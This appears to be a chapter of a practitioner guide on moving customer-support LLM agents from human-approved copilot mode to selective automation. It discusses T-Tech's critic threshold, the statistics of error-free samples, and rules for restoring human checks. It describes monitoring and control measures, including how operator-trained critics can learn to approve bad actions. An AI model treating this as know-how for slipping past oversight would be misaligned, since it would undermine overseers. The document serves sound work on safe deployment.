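The most detailed account of moving from copilot mode to selective automation comes from the Russian technology company T-Tech. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in the same software as the company's human operators. The agent reads the chat and the screen, clicks buttons, fills in forms and writes to customers.

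In the logging stage, which typically lasts a week, the software records what operators see and do. A language model with 7 billion parameters then learns to predict the operator's next action. In tests on past sessions, it predicted the right type of action 79% of the time, and both the type and the details correctly 65% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested with only a written prompt, scored 48% and 33%.

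In copilot mode, the agent carries out harmless steps itself and asks an operator to approve critical ones, such as sending a message or ending a chat. When an operator rejects a suggestion, the correction becomes a training example. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples raised the model's accuracy on previously rejected cases from 15% to 26% and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary ones. The model still got about three-quarters of these difficult cases wrong, so the company needed a way to identify them.

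T-Tech therefore trained a critic, a second model that reads the situation *s* and the proposed action *a* and estimates the chance that an operator would accept it. The agent may carry out a critical action only if the critic's score reaches a threshold τ:

$$c(s,a) \geq \tau$$

If a critical action does not pass the threshold τ, an operator takes over. This is a form of selective classification with a threshold learned from employees' decisions. The company sets τ so that operators would accept at least a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions that pass. It starts with old copilot data, then adjusts τ in a live calibration stage, where an operator still reviews each case before it closes. The agent can finish cases alone only after this stage.

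A 90% target would be far too low for the refund agent. About 99% of its replies are already good, so it could meet the target without any critic. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a conversation involves five critical actions, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, all five will be acceptable only 59% of the time.

### What do operators' acceptances measure?

Operators accepted routine actions much more often than written messages:

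| Suggested action | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.7% |
| Close the chat | 84.8% |
| Send a message | 50.8% |

This is a good reason to relax checks separately for each action. An average over all four actions could make the agent seem ready to write to customers when operators still reject half of its messages.

But operators sometimes reject acceptable suggestions. To study 9,370 suggestions rejected over four days, Borovkov and colleagues sampled 100 from each of seven groups. They estimate that the agent was wrong in 43.2% of cases. In another 37.2%, its suggestion was acceptable, but the operator preferred different wording, followed another permitted procedure or added an optional step. A further 6.9% involved something the agent could not see or do, such as read an image, and the rest had various causes.

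If the 37.2% applied equally to messages, about 69% of them would have been acceptable instead of 51%. The published results don't break the 37.2% down by action, so the real figure may differ. The retailer could get clearer evidence by adding a button for "correct, but I would word it differently".

Wrong acceptances are a greater danger. If employees tend to overlook false promises about used goods, a critic trained on their decisions will learn to approve them. The measured acceptance rate will also look excellent, because the same people made the decisions and supplied the labels. Before using acceptances to justify automation, the retailer should have someone with more time recheck a random sample of them.

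### How much time did T-Tech save?

T-Tech randomly assigned customers to different ways of working and measured the average time an operator actively spent on each customer:

| Selective automation compared with | Customers in each group | Operator time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 15,500 | 227 to 139 seconds | 39% |
| A scripted chatbot backed by operators | 77,000 | 125 to 105 seconds | 16% |
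| The same system with mandatory final approval | 17,000 | 188 to 150 seconds | 20% |

The paper mistakenly reports the last saving as 25%. Operator time fell by 37.53 seconds from 187.66, which is 20%. Dividing by the new time, 150.13 seconds, gives 25%. The other two savings are correctly calculated from the old time. The published confidence interval of 23% to 28% probably has the same error, since it excludes 20%.

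In the first comparison, the agent completed 45% of sessions without an operator. This figure includes sessions that timed out while the agent waited for a customer's reply. If the customer wrote later, the system counted a new session. Some of the 45% may therefore be sessions in which the customer gave up or later came back with the same problem.

It is also unclear how many messages the agent sent without human approval. In the description of the method, the critic can approve critical actions, including messages, but according to the ethics statement, sending messages requires explicit human approval. The 45% is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely write to customers unsupervised.

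Resolution quality did not change significantly in any of the three comparisons. Trained evaluators, who did not know how the company had handled each chat, scored 400 chats a day in each category on a scale from 0 to 100. This measures ordinary quality carefully, but an average can hide rare, serious failures. If one chat in 100 fell from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by one point, well within the daily margin of error of about three points. The evaluators' form has a category for misinformation with critical consequences, but the paper does not report how often they used it.

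### How much does a clean record prove?

Before relaxing a check on a serious error, the retailer needs to count that error directly. It should first define the error, for example as a leak of another customer's data or a false promise worth more than £200.

Suppose an employee reads *n* independent cases and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

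$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact formula for small medical trials, where researchers may see no serious side effect simply because they treated few patients. With no serious errors, 300 cases support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Each error raises the number of cases needed:

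| Serious errors found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Reading 3,000 replies takes 150 hours, and even if none contains a serious error, there could still be almost ten a day at full traffic. To support a limit of one a day, reviewers would have to read 30,000 replies, which would take 1,500 hours, and find no serious errors.

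A good agent can also fail the test. An agent that makes a serious error in only one of every 10,000 replies, on average, has a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 3,000 replies. After one error, the retailer should gather more evidence rather than conclude that the agent is worse than its target.

Whether a reply counts as clean also depends on who read it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the retailer's employees catch only 80% of serious errors, 3,000 apparently clean replies support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The length of follow-up matters too, because a false promise about returns may not cause trouble for four weeks.

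### What makes a clean record misleading?

Repeated testing can easily mislead the retailer. An agent with a 1% serious-error rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error. If the retailer restarts the count after every failed test and allows ten attempts, the unchanged agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Extending the test after finding errors causes a similar problem, though it looks more sensible. Suppose the retailer plans to read 3,000 cases, but extends the test to 4,750 if it finds one error and to 6,300 if it finds two. Each sample size is correct for a test planned at that length. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

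*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), which describes Netflix's software releases, calls this practice "peeking". Ordinary statistical tests keep their stated error rate only if a company runs them once per trial. Sequential tests allow repeated looks but usually need more data. The retailer could instead fix the number of cases beforehand and wait until the end to decide whether to relax the check. It should still look every day for reasons to stop, because ending a trial early for safety does not make a bad agent look good.

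The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 replies come from 500 conversations, one misunderstanding can cause errors in several replies, so the evidence may be closer to 500 cases, with a limit of 0.6%. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against counting repeated runs of the same task as new cases, and recommends grouping cases from the same customer or account.

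Early traffic may be too easy as well. Companies sensibly start with simple requests, but a clean record on those is weak evidence about hard ones. If only 2% of the 3,000 cases concern used goods, the retailer has 60 relevant cases, and its upper bound for them is 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists apply the 3/*n* rule to groups of patients, such as one age group. The retailer can apply it to each topic in the same way. Some topics are also seasonal, so a trial in June will include few questions about unwanted Christmas presents.

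### Which checks should go first?

A check is a good candidate for removal when it costs more than the errors it prevents. The break-even rates from the earlier cost calculations therefore determine how many clean cases the retailer needs:

| Check to remove | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employee approval where an error costs £200 | 0.94% | 320 |
| Grounding check before a promise of a £40 refund | 0.45% | 660 |
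| Automatic check before a £300 refund to another card | 0.03% | 8,900 |

At its current error rate of 1%, the refund agent has only about a 0.1% chance of making 660 promises in a row without an error, so it will have to improve before the shop can remove the grounding check. If the shop pays 20 large refunds a day to other cards, collecting 8,900 cases would take more than a year. The check on these refunds can be ordinary code that takes 20 ms, so there is little reason to remove it anyway.

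The calculation in the first row, which suggests that human approval is easy to drop, assumes that customers will behave the same afterwards. That may be true for delivery questions but probably isn't for refunds. Fraudsters have more reason to try once they learn that nobody checks, so a record collected under human approval may not predict what happens without it. The retailer should relax approval of refunds in small steps and keep it for payments to a different card.

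A cautious plan would begin with 1% of traffic, when employees have time to approve almost everything:

| Output | Checks at 1% of traffic | After enough clean cases | Keep permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery update | Quick check, then an employee | Quick check, with a grounding check after release | Quick check and a random audit |
| Explanation of the returns policy | Grounding check, then an employee | Grounding check, with an employee only for flagged replies | Grounding check and a random audit |
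| Refund up to £50 to the original card | Code, then an employee | Code alone | Code and a nightly comparison with the payment log |
| Larger refund to the original card | Code, then an employee | Raise the £50 limit gradually | Code, and an employee above the new limit |
| Refund to another card | Code, then an employee | No change | Code and an employee |

The retailer should test the agent together with its checks, because customers experience the result of both. In the running example, the guardrail releases 10 bad replies and reviewers wrongly approve another 18. The whole system therefore handles 99.72% of replies acceptably, whatever the agent's score alone. Chatrath and colleagues, whose comparison of medical agents produced the two systems with similar accuracy but different review needs, express this as

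$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where *c* is the share of cases the system accepts without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the success rate of the cases that people review. Reducing review raises *c*, but it may also lower *a*, because the newly released cases are usually the less certain ones.

The recommended procedure is to choose a threshold on one set of cases, freeze it and test it on another. This keeps the company from relying on a threshold that only happened to suit the first set. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound for *R*, and not just the estimate, reaches the target. If it fails, the company may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

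The company can often reuse old drafts for this test if the check only decides whether to release a finished reply, but not if it intervenes during a conversation. For example, when an employee corrects the agent's second step, the third step starts from the corrected situation, and nobody knows what the agent would have done without the correction. Removing that kind of check requires a new live trial or a good simulation.

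### When should the checks come back?

The evidence for lighter checks applies to a particular agent, policy and group of customers. When one of these changes, the retailer should restore the affected checks before it knows whether anything has gone wrong:

| Event | Checks to restore | What must happen before relaxing them again |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of a customer's data | Stop access to the affected tool | Correct the cause, then begin a new count |
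| False promise worth more than £200 | Human approval for that topic | Find the cause, test similar cases and begin a new count |
| New returns policy | Human approval for replies about returns | Update the documents and labels, then collect new cases |
| New language model | All the checks used at launch | Repeat the full tests, then start again at 1% of traffic |
| New tool or missing records | Human approval for actions that depend on them | Confirm that the agent and its guardrails receive the right data |

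Restoring checks only for the types of problem that need them limits the extra work. T-Tech gives each type its own agent and critic. For each type, it monitors the estimated precision of critical actions, how often operators correct the agent, repeat contacts and customer satisfaction. If any of these crosses its limit, that type returns to copilot mode. The company then retrains both models on recent cases, sets the critic's threshold again and repeats the calibration stage. Rare types stay in copilot mode until there are enough examples to train on.

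*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), which surveys agents that maintain computer systems, recommends the stricter response of returning the agent to shadow mode if unsupported actions become more common or the coverage of the system's monitoring data changes. At the refund desk, a broken link to the order database would be a good reason to do this even if nobody had complained.

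A change that seems minor can also invalidate old evidence. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises treating every version that changes during a live trial as a new candidate, unless the company has separately justified a method for testing a system that keeps learning. Starting again after every corrected spelling mistake would keep the agent in testing indefinitely, so the retailer could require a full restart for a new model and rerun only the relevant tests for a small change to one instruction.

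The rule for stopping also has to suit the error. One leak of personal data should be enough, but stopping after a single less serious error would happen too often. Suppose the retailer accepts an average of one false £40 promise a day. If it restores human approval whenever it finds four or more in a day, a false alarm will occur about once every 53 days. If the average rises to five, the rule will trigger on about 73% of days.

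Someone must have the authority to act on that rule at night as well as during office hours. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends naming who has that authority before a live trial, and recording which version ran, when it started and stopped, how many cases it handled and why the company withdrew it. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* uses feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A similar switch would let a supervisor restore human approval without waiting for a developer to release new code.

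The switch is useful only if people are available to approve replies. If the retailer returns 1,000 replies a day to human approval, it needs another 50 hours of review each day. Three reviewers working 12 hours each provide only 36 hours, and flagged replies already take up about 22 of those. A company that cuts its review team as soon as it relaxes its checks may be unable to restore the checks. It should keep some trained employees who can be called in from other work, or be ready to pause the agent on that topic and answer customers by email.
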